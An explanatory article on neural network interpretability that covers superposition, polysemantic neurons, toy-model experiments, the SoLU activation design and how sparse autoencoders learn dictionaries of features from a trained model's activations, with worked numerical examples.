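# Post hoc interpretability: training a network for performance and explaining it afterwards with dictionary learning

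## Two ways to get a network people can understand

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that an automatic procedure has adjusted, rather than on rules that somebody wrote. Its developers can inspect all of those numbers and still be unable to say how the network reaches an answer. Interpretability research tries to explain how it does, and researchers disagree about when that work should begin. In post hoc interpretability, developers train the network for performance and afterwards look for structure that people can understand, usually with a technique called dictionary learning. In built-in interpretability, they change the data, the design or the training so that people can understand the network's working parts from the start.

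### What a language model learns, and from what

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The loss, which measures the error in this prediction, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that does come next. It is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 0.11 for nine tenths. An optimisation procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss, and repeats this over billions of tokens.

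Those adjustable numbers are the weights. A layer of the network takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each slot in the resulting list is a neuron, and the full list a layer produces for one input is its activation. If a layer has two neurons, one can plot its activation as a point on a sheet of paper. In the same way, the activation of a layer with 512 neurons is a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space.

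The loss depends only on the output probabilities, so two networks that make the same predictions score the same, however different they are inside. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. If you multiply the lists of numbers that represent words in a model by any invertible matrix, and apply the inverse matrix to the weights that follow, the model's output stays the same even though the numbers for each word are completely different. Adebayo (2024) writes in *Interpretable Intelligence* that whatever order does exist inside a language model emerged purely from the pressure to predict the next token.

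People who want a readable network are therefore asking for more than performance. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) traced this demand to cases where the formal objective doesn't capture the real consequences of using a model. One example is a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk, and testing the model's accuracy on past records would not have revealed the problem.

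### Neurons with several meanings

The obvious place to start interpreting a network is its neurons. If each neuron responded to one recognisable thing, a researcher could label them all and then trace how the weights connect the labelled neurons. Some neurons do respond to one recognisable thing, and these are called monosemantic. For example, researchers have found neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves and to little else.

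Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. InceptionV1 also has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a later Anthropic paper, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) looked for the same phenomenon in about the simplest language model that nobody could yet explain. They trained this model, a transformer (the standard design for language models) with a single layer of 512 neurons, to predict the next token on 100 billion tokens of text. One of its neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to request a web page) and Korean text.

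Nobody can put a useful label on that neuron, because its activity shows only that the input belongs to one of four unrelated kinds, and each of its outgoing weights applies to all four. A neuron's strongest responses can also mislead. Elhage and colleagues cite earlier work on language models in which neurons seemed to have a single meaning, judging by the inputs that activated them most, but responded more weakly to other things as well. They add that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models, which makes the neuron a poor unit for explaining the systems people most want explained.

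### Features as directions

If neurons are the wrong unit, we need another, and most of the field uses the feature, a property of the input that the network represents. The term is hard to define precisely. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as any function of the input, which is too broad, and as any concept that people understand, which excludes concepts a network might learn before people do. They settled loosely on a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and conceded that this definition is slightly circular.

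They also assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words. Subtract the list for "man" from the list for "king", add the list for "woman", and the result lies close to the list for "queen", as though one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. On this view an activation is a weighted sum,

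activation ≈ x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where each W is the direction of one feature and each x is the strength with which that feature is present. A monosemantic neuron is the special case in which a feature's direction runs exactly along the axis of one neuron.

### The superposition hypothesis

A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks represent more than d features by giving them overlapping directions. If so, neurons must be polysemantic, because features outnumber neurons.

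Three features in a layer of two neurons are enough to show how this can work. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use colours. Red gets the direction (1, 0), green gets (−1/2, √3/2) and blue gets (−1/2, −√3/2), so that the three arrows point 120 degrees apart. If r, g and b are the amounts of each colour, the two neurons take these values:

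- neuron 1: r − g/2 − b/2
- neuron 2: (√3/2)(g − b)

Neuron 1's activation rises with red and falls with green and blue, and neuron 2 mixes green with blue. Neither neuron corresponds to a single colour, but we can recover each colour by multiplying the activation vector by that colour's direction, coordinate by coordinate, adding the products, and applying ReLU to the sum.

| Colours present | Activation | Readings for red, green, blue | After ReLU |
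|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| red, green and blue | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only red is present, the readout is exact, because red's overlap with the other two directions is negative and ReLU sets it to zero. With two colours at full strength, the readout still identifies the right pair but gives each at half strength. This loss is called interference, and it can erase a colour entirely. A faint green (0.4) beside a full red gives a green reading of −0.1, which ReLU sets to zero. A better method could still recover the green, because every mixture of at most two colours has its own point in the plane. If all three colours can be present, no method can always recover them, because different mixtures can share a point. White, with all three colours at full strength, lands on the same point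 as black, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that a dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink (1, 2/3, 2/3) also coincide.

So the scheme depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are present at any one time. That is plausible for language, where most tokens have nothing to do with any given person, place or programming language. The scheme also improves with size, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied an idealised case in which every feature is either on or off. They proved that if the directions are spread as evenly as possible, the ReLU readout identifies exactly which features are on, as long as the number that are on stays below a limit of the order of the square root of the number of neurons. If features switch on at random, the readout also works,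 with high probability, when more of them are on.

### Evidence from toy models

That superposition can work does not mean that training produces it. Elhage and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to understand completely. They generated artificial inputs made of n features, each of them zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the n numbers into a smaller list of m numbers and then rebuild the originals, by the formula

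x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of features, the columns of W are the directions, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. The loss weighted some features more than others.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how sparse they were. When every feature was always present, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four of them, in pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The colour triangle is a similar arrangement. Elhage and colleagues regard an equilateral triangle as optimal for three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions.

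The mathematics accounts for the pattern. For a network without ReLU, the loss is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where I is the importance of a feature and Wⱼ·Wᵢ measures how far two directions overlap. The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features. The right-hand sum is the price of interference, and without ReLU it is always high enough that storing more features than there are dimensions never pays. ReLU changes the price. When a single feature is active, a negative overlap costs nothing, and a small negative offset can cancel a small positive overlap. The sparser the features, the more often the network is in that cheap situation.

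In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues had a network compute with features as well as store them. The network used 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. If each neuron serves only one feature, the task takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features. As the features became sparser, more neurons became polysemantic, until all of them were, and the network computed usable approximations for more than 20 features.

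These results establish that ordinary training produces superposition when features are sparse and outnumber the neurons, but not that a language model meets those conditions. The experimenters wrote the list of features themselves, and nobody has such a list for a real model. The paper calls it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and some researchers doubt that superposition is what makes real neurons hard to read.

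Superposition is one explanation for the polysemanticity that researchers observe. The research post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways to have polysemantic neurons without superposition. In the simplest, a layer has as many neurons as features and the features are at right angles to each other, but their directions don't line up with the neurons' axes. For example, if two features in a two-neuron layer are rotated 45 degrees from the axes, each neuron responds to both. Bricken and colleagues also found polysemantic neurons in networks they had trained in a way that rules out superposition.

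### Post hoc and built-in interpretability

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the built-in approach, defines post hoc methods as those that apply external tools to a trained, fixed model. Built-in methods, which the survey calls intrinsic, put the readable components on the path of the computation, so that changing a component directly changes the output. The survey classes sparse autoencoders, the small auxiliary networks that usually perform dictionary learning on language models, as post hoc. Its built-in methods include concept bottlenecks, in which a prediction has to pass through units with assigned human meanings, and training methods that force most of a network's connections or units to be inactive. They also include designs that let some information bypass the readable units to preserve performance, although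 those units then account for only part of the model's computation.

Lipton's essay used "post hoc" more loosely, for any explanation that gives useful information about a model without necessarily showing how the model works, such as a verbal justification or a picture of which pixels mattered. The essay treated transparency as the opposite of post hoc explanation.

### Three ways out

Elhage and colleagues had a practical reason to care about superposition. They hoped that a complete list of a model's features would let researchers make claims about everything the model can do, for example that no feature connected with deception takes part in a certain behaviour. Without superposition the list of neurons could serve as that list. With it, researchers have to obtain the features some other way, and the paper names three:

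1. Create models without superposition.
2. Train a model normally and afterwards find an overcomplete basis, that is, a set of directions more numerous than the neurons, that describes how its features are arranged.
3. Combine the two, by changing the model enough to make the directions easier to find and then finding them.

The first way is easy in the toy models, where a penalty on the total size of the activations removes superposition but raises the loss. The second is dictionary learning, which searches a large table of activations for a set of directions such that each activation is close to a weighted sum of just a few of them. This doesn't affect performance, because the model itself does not change. For the third, Elhage and colleagues expected that developers could remove a little superposition with almost no increase in loss. Training should settle at the amount of superposition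 where the loss is lowest, and small changes near that minimum barely affect the loss. They thought all three ways were feasible for toy models and very difficult for serious language models.

The dispute between post hoc and built-in interpretability is largely about which of these to pursue, although built-in interpretability also includes designs, such as concept bottlenecks, that assign meanings to units in advance. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic explored all three ways and chose to learn a dictionary from the finished model. Guide Labs, which Adebayo co-founded, favours building interpretability into training. Its *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents this as the opposite of training the strongest opaque model and explaining it afterwards. Other researchers, like Bricken and colleagues, do not change how the network is trained, but they do not use a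 dictionary either. They study the finished network through its neurons, through simple classifiers trained on its activations, or by changing its parts and observing the output.

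## The argument for training first and explaining afterwards

In papers from 2022 and 2023, Anthropic's researchers made the strongest case for explaining a network after training. They had first tried to design language models whose neurons would be readable from the start, but they gave this up for two reasons. Superposition seemed to improve performance, so removing it would probably make the models worse, and neurons stayed polysemantic even in models with no superposition.

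### What superposition adds to performance

Many features of language are extremely rare. Elhage and colleagues use themselves as an example. Language models have learned about several of them, although their names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens. A neuron reserved for one of these people would almost never be active. With superposition, many such features can share the same neurons, which Elhage and colleagues describe as a noisy simulation of a much larger network where every feature has its own neuron. A model with n neurons might then perform as well as a monosemantic model with kn neurons, where k could be large. Removing the superposition while keeping n neurons would lose the benefit of the larger network.

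Dictionary learning avoids this loss because it doesn't alter the model. The model's predictions stay the same as long as it runs on its own activations rather than the dictionary's approximation of them.

Later work supports the idea that superposition helps. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues on features that differed in frequency. They controlled the amount of superposition separately from the data, through a term in the training procedure that either shrinks the weights or pushes each feature's direction towards full length. Among networks with the same number of dimensions, m, those with more superposition had a lower loss. A network with no superposition represents the m most frequent features and ignores the rest, so its loss is about

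L ≈ (4/3) Σᵢ﹥ₘ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the frequency of the i-th most common feature and 4/3 is the average squared strength of a feature when it is present. Under strong superposition the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from overlaps between directions. When many directions share m dimensions, their average squared overlap is about 1/m, so the loss falls in proportion to 1/m. Suppose the frequencies fall off as 1/i^1.5 and features vastly outnumber dimensions. By these formulas, doubling m lowers the loss by about 29 percent without superposition and by half with it.

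Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and measured the overlaps in the matrix that turns a model's last activation into a score for each token. The overlaps shrank roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on model size shrank as 1/m^0.91. This fits the toy model, but the evidence is indirect. Nobody removed superposition from these models to see how their performance changed, and the tokens in a vocabulary are only a stand-in for the features inside a network. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss must come from the processing in a model's layers, which their toy networks don't have.

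### Compute is the real constraint

Elhage and colleagues qualified their argument. Comparing n neurons with kn neurons makes sense if neurons are scarce, but developers are limited by compute, the number of arithmetic operations a model performs. In most designs, compute rises with the number of neurons because every neuron runs on every token. A mixture-of-experts model avoids this by dividing its neurons into blocks called experts and using a small component called a router to pick a few experts for each input. For example, neurons that specialise in German need not run on French text. If one expert in k runs at a time, the model can have k times as many neurons for about the same compute.

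Elhage and colleagues also considered an extreme case in which a model uses compute only for the neurons that are active. Developers could then replace a neuron that serves ten rare features with ten dedicated neurons without using more compute, since usually no more than one of them would run, and the interference would disappear. They thought this case was unrealistically optimistic. Still, it led them to believe that a competitive model without superposition might be possible, and they predicted that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition than ordinary ones.

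Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested the prediction on toy models in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*. They trained an ordinary network to store 100 features in 20 dimensions and compared it with networks that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The ordinary network stored the most features per dimension, and superposition decreased as the number of experts grew. The ordinary network also had the lowest loss at every level of sparsity, though the gap narrowed with more experts.

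That comparison kept total parameters equal, so the mixture-of-experts networks used less compute on each input. The qualification by Elhage and colleagues, however, concerns models with equal compute. In smaller experiments with two or three features, Chaudhari and colleagues kept active parameters equal instead, and the average loss fell as they added experts. Both results agree with the prediction, but the data were synthetic and the networks were tiny. Chaudhari and colleagues also use "monosemantic" to mean "with less superposition", so individual neurons inside an expert could still respond to several features.

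### SoLU, a design for readable neurons

Shortly before the toy models, the same group had tried to reduce superposition in full language models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the non-linear function that a transformer applies to its neurons. Standard models often use GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The replacement was

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax takes the exponential of every number in a list and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. SoLU multiplies the original list by these numbers, coordinate by coordinate. Large values therefore suppress small ones:

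- (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes roughly (4, 0, 0, 0)
- (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0)
- (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)

A feature that lies along one neuron's axis passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over many neurons shrinks. This creates pressure during training for features to line up with neurons.

Models that used SoLU alone performed like standard models 30 to 50 percent smaller, and the gap grew with model size. The researchers didn't think developers would accept this, because the largest language models already cost millions of dollars to train, and a less efficient design would require millions more to reach the same performance. They removed the gap by following SoLU with a LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides the result by its standard deviation. With this addition, models of up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters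 performed like standard models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size.

To find out whether the neurons had become more readable, some of the researchers rated 600 of them, half from SoLU models and half from standard ones, without knowing which were which. They spent a minute or two per neuron on about 20 passages that activated it strongly, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest responses. In models of 1 to 40 layers, about 35 percent of neurons were interpretable in the standard models and about 60 percent in the SoLU models. At 64 layers the increase was smaller, from 33 to 42 percent. In a test of 60 neurons, a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the other two designs, so SoLU probably did not cause the whole improvement.

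LayerNorm also allowed features to stay spread across several neurons despite SoLU. Take a feature spread over four neurons as (1, −1, 1, −1). SoLU reduces it to about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), and LayerNorm then restores it to (1, −1, 1, −1). The researchers looked at activations before the LayerNorm, where such a feature is faint and easily missed, but the rest of the model receives it at full strength. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". The neuron's weak responses included far more unrelated text after the LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but Elhage and colleagues thought the difference too large to be an artefact. They warned that someone who studied only the SoLU activations could wrongly believe they had understood every feature.

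The SoLU experiments support the performance argument to a degree. Performance fell when SoLU suppressed features spread over several neurons, and recovered when LayerNorm let them through again. The researchers called this circumstantial evidence for superposition. They had added LayerNorm to make training easier, however, and that may also explain some of the recovery. The interpretability ratings now look like weaker evidence than they did at the time. In a later note on the paper, the team said they had become more pessimistic about the measure because a neuron's strongest responses reveal little about its weaker ones, especially once designers optimise for the strongest.

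### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

SoLU discourages superposition but does not prevent it. Bricken and colleagues later trained models with one-hot activations, in which only one neuron can be active at a time. This makes superposition impossible, because representing a feature by a direction between the neurons' axes requires several neurons to be active at once. They had expected models without superposition to perform badly but to be very useful for research. However, they found that individual neurons could still be polysemantic.

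Bricken and colleagues explain this with a small calculation. Their example model has a single neuron that is either on or off. Each input has exactly one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines a different next token. The model can give one set of next-token probabilities when the neuron is on and another when it is off.

Suppose the neuron fires on A alone. When it is on, the model predicts token A with certainty and the loss is zero. In the other three quarters of cases the model knows only that the answer is B, C or D, so it gives each a probability of one third, for a loss of ln 3. The average is

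(3/4) × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

Now suppose the neuron fires on both A and B. Whether it is on or off, two answers remain and each gets a probability of one half. The loss is always

ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss because an on-off signal carries the most information when it divides the possibilities evenly, and a neuron that responds to only one of four features divides them unevenly. With one-hot activations, the same comparison applies to each neuron in a larger model. From this reasoning and their experiments, Bricken and colleagues concluded that training on cross-entropy, the loss used for language models, will generally favour representing many features ambiguously over a few clearly. They no longer believed that changing the architecture could produce a fully monosemantic language model.

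### How far the calculation reaches

The example has only one neuron for four features, and its result depends on that shortage. Bricken and colleagues don't vary these numbers, but their calculation is easy to extend. With six equally likely features and two neurons, at most one of which fires at a time, the neurons can divide the features into three groups, one for each neuron and one for when neither fires. If each neuron fires for one feature, the other four fall in the third group, and the loss is (4/6) × ln 4, or about 0.92. If each neuron fires for two features, only two fall in the third group, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The table extends this comparison to other numbers of neurons.

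| Neurons | Loss with one feature per neuron | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.34 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

With four neurons, the monosemantic arrangement does as well as the best alternative, and with five it gives a perfect prediction. So in this calculation, polysemantic neurons have an advantage only when there are too few neurons for the features. The result also depends on the features being equally common. If A occurs in half of all inputs and B, C and D share the other half equally, a single neuron does best by firing on A alone, which gives a loss of about 0.55, compared with 0.61 for firing on A and B. This exception probably matters little for language, where hardly any feature is as common as all the others combined.

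Nobody knows how many features a language model would need to represent, so the number of neurons it would need is also unknown. But Bricken and colleagues' conclusion about language models in general is broader than the calculation supports. The largest dictionary they trained had 131,072 units for a layer of 512 neurons. A developer could in principle put that many neurons in the layer itself, and if they were enough for the features, the calculation would no longer be an argument against the design. The obstacle would be the compute needed to run them, which is again the question that mixture-of-experts models raise. Later models designed to be interpretable, some with units tied to named concepts and some with very few connections, are attempts to get around the obstacles that Anthropic's researchers described.

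### Why squared error behaves differently

The calculation also depends on the kind of loss. Bricken and colleagues point out that models trained on squared error, the squared difference between the output and the target, need not have the same problem. Redoing their four-feature example with squared error, which they don't do, shows why. The target is now a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. The best output for a group of s features is 1/s for each of them, which gives a squared error of 1 − 1/s. A neuron that fires on A alone leaves the other three features in one group, so the average error is (3/4) × (2/3) = 0.5. A neuron that fires on A and B splits the features into two groups of two, so the average error is also 0.5.

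The tie comes from how the two losses depend on group size. With N equally likely features, a group of s features adds (s/N) × ln s to the cross-entropy, which grows at an increasing rate with s. Moving a feature from a large group to a small one therefore lowers the loss. Under squared error the group adds (s − 1)/N, so each feature beyond the first adds the same amount whichever group it joins. Any difference in importance can then break the tie in favour of a monosemantic neuron. If an error on token A counts double, firing on A alone still gives a loss of 0.5, while firing on A and B gives 0.625.

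In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained larger toy models, with 1,024 neurons, to recover 512 features from 64 numbers. Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same squared error with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In one of the most monosemantic networks, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, and 5 had two. On another task, computing absolute values, the more monosemantic networks had the lower loss. These networks had twice as many neurons as features, though, and Jermyn and colleagues found that giving a network more neurons made it more monosemantic but required more compute. When they tried simple ways of making the larger networks sparse to reduce the compute, the loss rose substantially.

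Squared error doesn't prevent superposition by itself. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues used it and still packed five features into two dimensions. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out when this happens in another toy model trained on squared error. They measured the share of a dimension that each feature gets, which they call its capacity:

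Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and overlap with other features reduces it. The capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions, so loss is lowest when capacity goes to the features that reduce it most. The most important features get a whole dimension each, less important ones share dimensions, and the least important get none. Scherlis and colleagues found that this sharing depends on sparsity. When features are dense enough, each one gets either a full dimension or nothing.

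Dictionary learning therefore has to combine squared error with a requirement that few units be active at once. The sparse autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues used minimises the squared difference between an activation and its reconstruction, and penalises its units' activity to keep most of them off. The squared error avoids the incentive they had found in language models, and the sparsity discourages superposition from forming again inside the dictionary.

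### Other advantages of explaining afterwards

A method that starts from recorded activations works on existing models. Researchers don't have to persuade a developer to adopt a new design, and they can study a model that people already use instead of a more readable substitute that might work differently. They can also replace a poor dictionary without retraining the model. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of many sizes on the same transformers, which let them compare several decompositions of one network.

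Dictionary learning doesn't need a list of concepts in advance either. Bricken and colleagues gave their autoencoder no labels, yet one of its units responded mainly to text in Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens. No single neuron in the layer responded this way. Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of features partly to expose dangers nobody had thought to look for, which a list of concepts written beforehand can't include.

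The third advantage concerns evidence. If developers train a model to have readable units, training can make the units look more readable while important features move elsewhere. SoLU came close to this. A model trained only for performance is under no pressure to look readable. The dictionary is also fitted without any information about how its directions affect the model's output, so researchers can use those effects as a separate test. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic-script unit's contribution from the layer, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. They took this as a sign that the unit reflected something the model used, and not just a pattern in the text.

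### The costs that Anthropic's researchers acknowledged

Leaving the model alone makes some things harder, including counting its features, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledged in 2022. In a monosemantic model, the number of features can be found by counting the neurons, but someone who fits a dictionary has to choose how many directions to look for without knowing how many features there are.

A feature found by dictionary learning is a direction spread over many neurons, not a component of the network. Researchers can read a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights directly, but they have to work out the connections of a feature, which Elhage and colleagues call a "virtual neuron", from the weights of all the neurons it is spread over. This adds another layer of interpretation between the explanation and the computation.

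They also worried about scale. For a very large language model, they imagined a table of activations covering millions of neurons and billions of tokens, and a dictionary that might need a thousand times as many directions as neurons, or more. They considered this a major engineering challenge that AI companies' training systems were not set up to handle.

Interference between features raises the loss, which pushes training towards less superposition. This somewhat helps designers who try to train a model without superposition. Researchers who start from a finished model get no such help and have to untangle however much superposition training produced.

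An unchanged model also keeps any weaknesses that superposition causes. In a toy model with superposition, an attacker can disturb an important feature by making small changes to the many others that overlap with it. Elhage and colleagues found that, as superposition formed, the toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such attacks. They were reluctant to say how far this explains the attacks that work on real networks, for which there are other good theories. If superposition contributes, a dictionary might help researchers understand the weakness, but removing it would still require changing the model.

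## How dictionary learning explains a trained network

In dictionary learning, researchers freeze a trained model's weights, record its activations, and train a sparse autoencoder on those activations. The autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, one for each of its units, which are called latents. Researchers then label the latents, test the labels by changing the model's activations, and trace how latents in one layer affect those in later layers.

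### Collecting activations

A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, a running total that carries information from one layer to the next. Researchers can record activations at any of these points, and the choice limits what they can find. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that the residual stream contains accumulated information, while the output of an MLP or an attention block shows only what that component contributed.

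Bricken and colleagues ran 40 million passages of text through their one-layer transformer and recorded the activations of its 512 neurons for 250 tokens from each passage, which gave 10 billion activation vectors. They shuffled the vectors so that every training step drew on many different passages, and trained the dictionary on just over 8 billion of them without repeating any. More data seemed to make the latents sharper and easier to interpret, although this was a subjective judgement.

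### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The autoencoder's encoder turns an activation into a list of latent strengths, and its decoder turns those strengths back into an approximation of the activation:

f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the activation, a list of n numbers.
- E is the encoder matrix. It has one row for each latent, which produces that latent's reading in the same way as a colour's direction did in the earlier example.
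- b is a list of offsets, one for each latent, that raise or lower the readings.
- f is the list of latent strengths. It has m entries, and m is usually much larger than n.
- D is the decoder matrix, or dictionary. Each column is the direction of one latent in activation space.
- c is a list of n offsets that starts out as a typical activation. The autoencoder subtracts it at the beginning and adds it back at the end.
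- x̂ is the rebuilt activation.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise the average, over all the recorded activations, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the latent strengths. A larger λ makes the strengths sparser but the reconstruction less accurate. Each column of D must have length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve every strength and double the length of every column, which would halve the penalty without making the strengths sparser.

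The colour example shows what the encoder and decoder do. Suppose the columns of D are the three colour directions, E is the transpose of D, and all the offsets are zero. Each latent is then computed from the input's component along its own direction.

| Features present | Activation | Latent strengths (red, green, blue) | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 |
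| red and green at strength 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 |
| all three at strength 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The autoencoder recovers a single feature exactly, but when two features occur together, interference halves their recovered strengths. Dictionary learning therefore depends on sparsity, as superposition does. When all three features are present, the squared error is zero even though the autoencoder has missed every feature, so a low reconstruction error doesn't prove that a dictionary has found the right features.

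### Why a weak encoder

No other choice of E and b would solve the problem of the two colours. Suppose the red latent must equal 1 for red alone, for red with green and for red with blue. Then adding green or blue can't change its value. But the three directions sum to zero, so adding red can't change it either, and the latent has the same value whether or not red is present. A stronger method could search combinations of directions and find that red and green together match the activation exactly.

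Bricken and colleagues tried several such methods before choosing the autoencoder, partly because it can handle billions of activations. They were also concerned that a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot access. Recovering a long sparse list exactly from a shorter one is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in every case, and the network certainly isn't solving it that way. The encoder, like an MLP, takes weighted sums and applies a simple non-linear function, so the two should have roughly the same ability to read features out of superposition.

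The argument is plausible, but it compares an encoder with a single MLP. Later layers of a deep model can use what earlier layers computed, so the whole model may be able to recover features that the encoder misses.

The encoder is still less constrained than the colour example suggests, since E need not be the transpose of D. Bricken and colleagues found that latents with similar directions in D had rows in E that tilted away from each other, which helps the encoder distinguish them. When Neel Nanda replicated the work on another one-layer model, the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder row and its decoder column was only 0.5, where 1 would mean that they pointed the same way. He thought this was because the encoder has to detect a feature while avoiding interference from others, whereas the decoder only has to reproduce the feature's direction.

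Some latents stop responding to any input during training. Four times in the first 100,000 of a million training steps, Bricken and colleagues redirected latents that had been inactive for 12,500 steps toward activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly. This gave more interpretable latents and a lower loss.

"Towards Monosemanticity" found no single number that measured how good a dictionary was. The total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data didn't track how interpretable the latents seemed, so the paper combined reconstruction error with manual inspection of the latents, counts of how often they were active, and tests on toy models with known features.

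### What the newer variants repair

The L1 penalty reduces both the number of active latents and the strength of their activations. Suppose one feature is present at strength a, and its latent has activation f. The loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest when f = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the best activation is 1.9 for a feature of strength 2 and 0.2 for a feature of strength 0.3.

The encoder causes a similar problem. Suppose that interference from other features gives a latent a false reading of 0.2. An offset of −0.3 would reduce it to zero, but would also lower a true reading of 2 to 1.7. Google DeepMind (2024) described this as a trade-off between detecting which features are present and estimating how strong they are.

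JumpReLU separates the two goals. It gives every latent its own threshold, leaves readings above the threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. With a threshold of 0.3, the false reading of 0.2 becomes zero and the true reading of 2 stays at 2. JumpReLU autoencoders also replace the L1 penalty with an L0 penalty, which counts the active latents. Weakening a latent doesn't reduce this penalty unless the latent becomes inactive. However, the count changes in jumps, so ordinary training has no slope to follow. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, therefore use an approximate gradient for the thresholds. They also penalise departures from a target number of active latents, and add a further penalty on latents that are active too often. An aggressive version of that further penalty eliminated every latent that was active on more than 10 percent of tokens.

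TopK avoids the shrinking more simply. It keeps the K strongest latents for each activation, sets the others to zero and trains on the squared error alone. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) proposed it because it controls sparsity directly and removes the need to tune a penalty. TopK also gives every token the same number of latents, however complicated the token is. BatchTopK relaxes this by applying the limit to a whole batch of tokens. With K = 50 and 1,000 tokens, it keeps the 50,000 largest strengths across the batch, so some tokens can use more than 50 latents and others fewer.

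The choice of K can greatly affect how many features TopK recovers. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which TopK recovered 98.4 percent of them at K = 20 and 23.4 percent at K = 50. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers usually compare variants by sparsity and reconstruction. BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK, but Lamsiyah and colleagues looked at a comparison of BatchTopK with JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, and found mixed results for the effect on the model's predictions.

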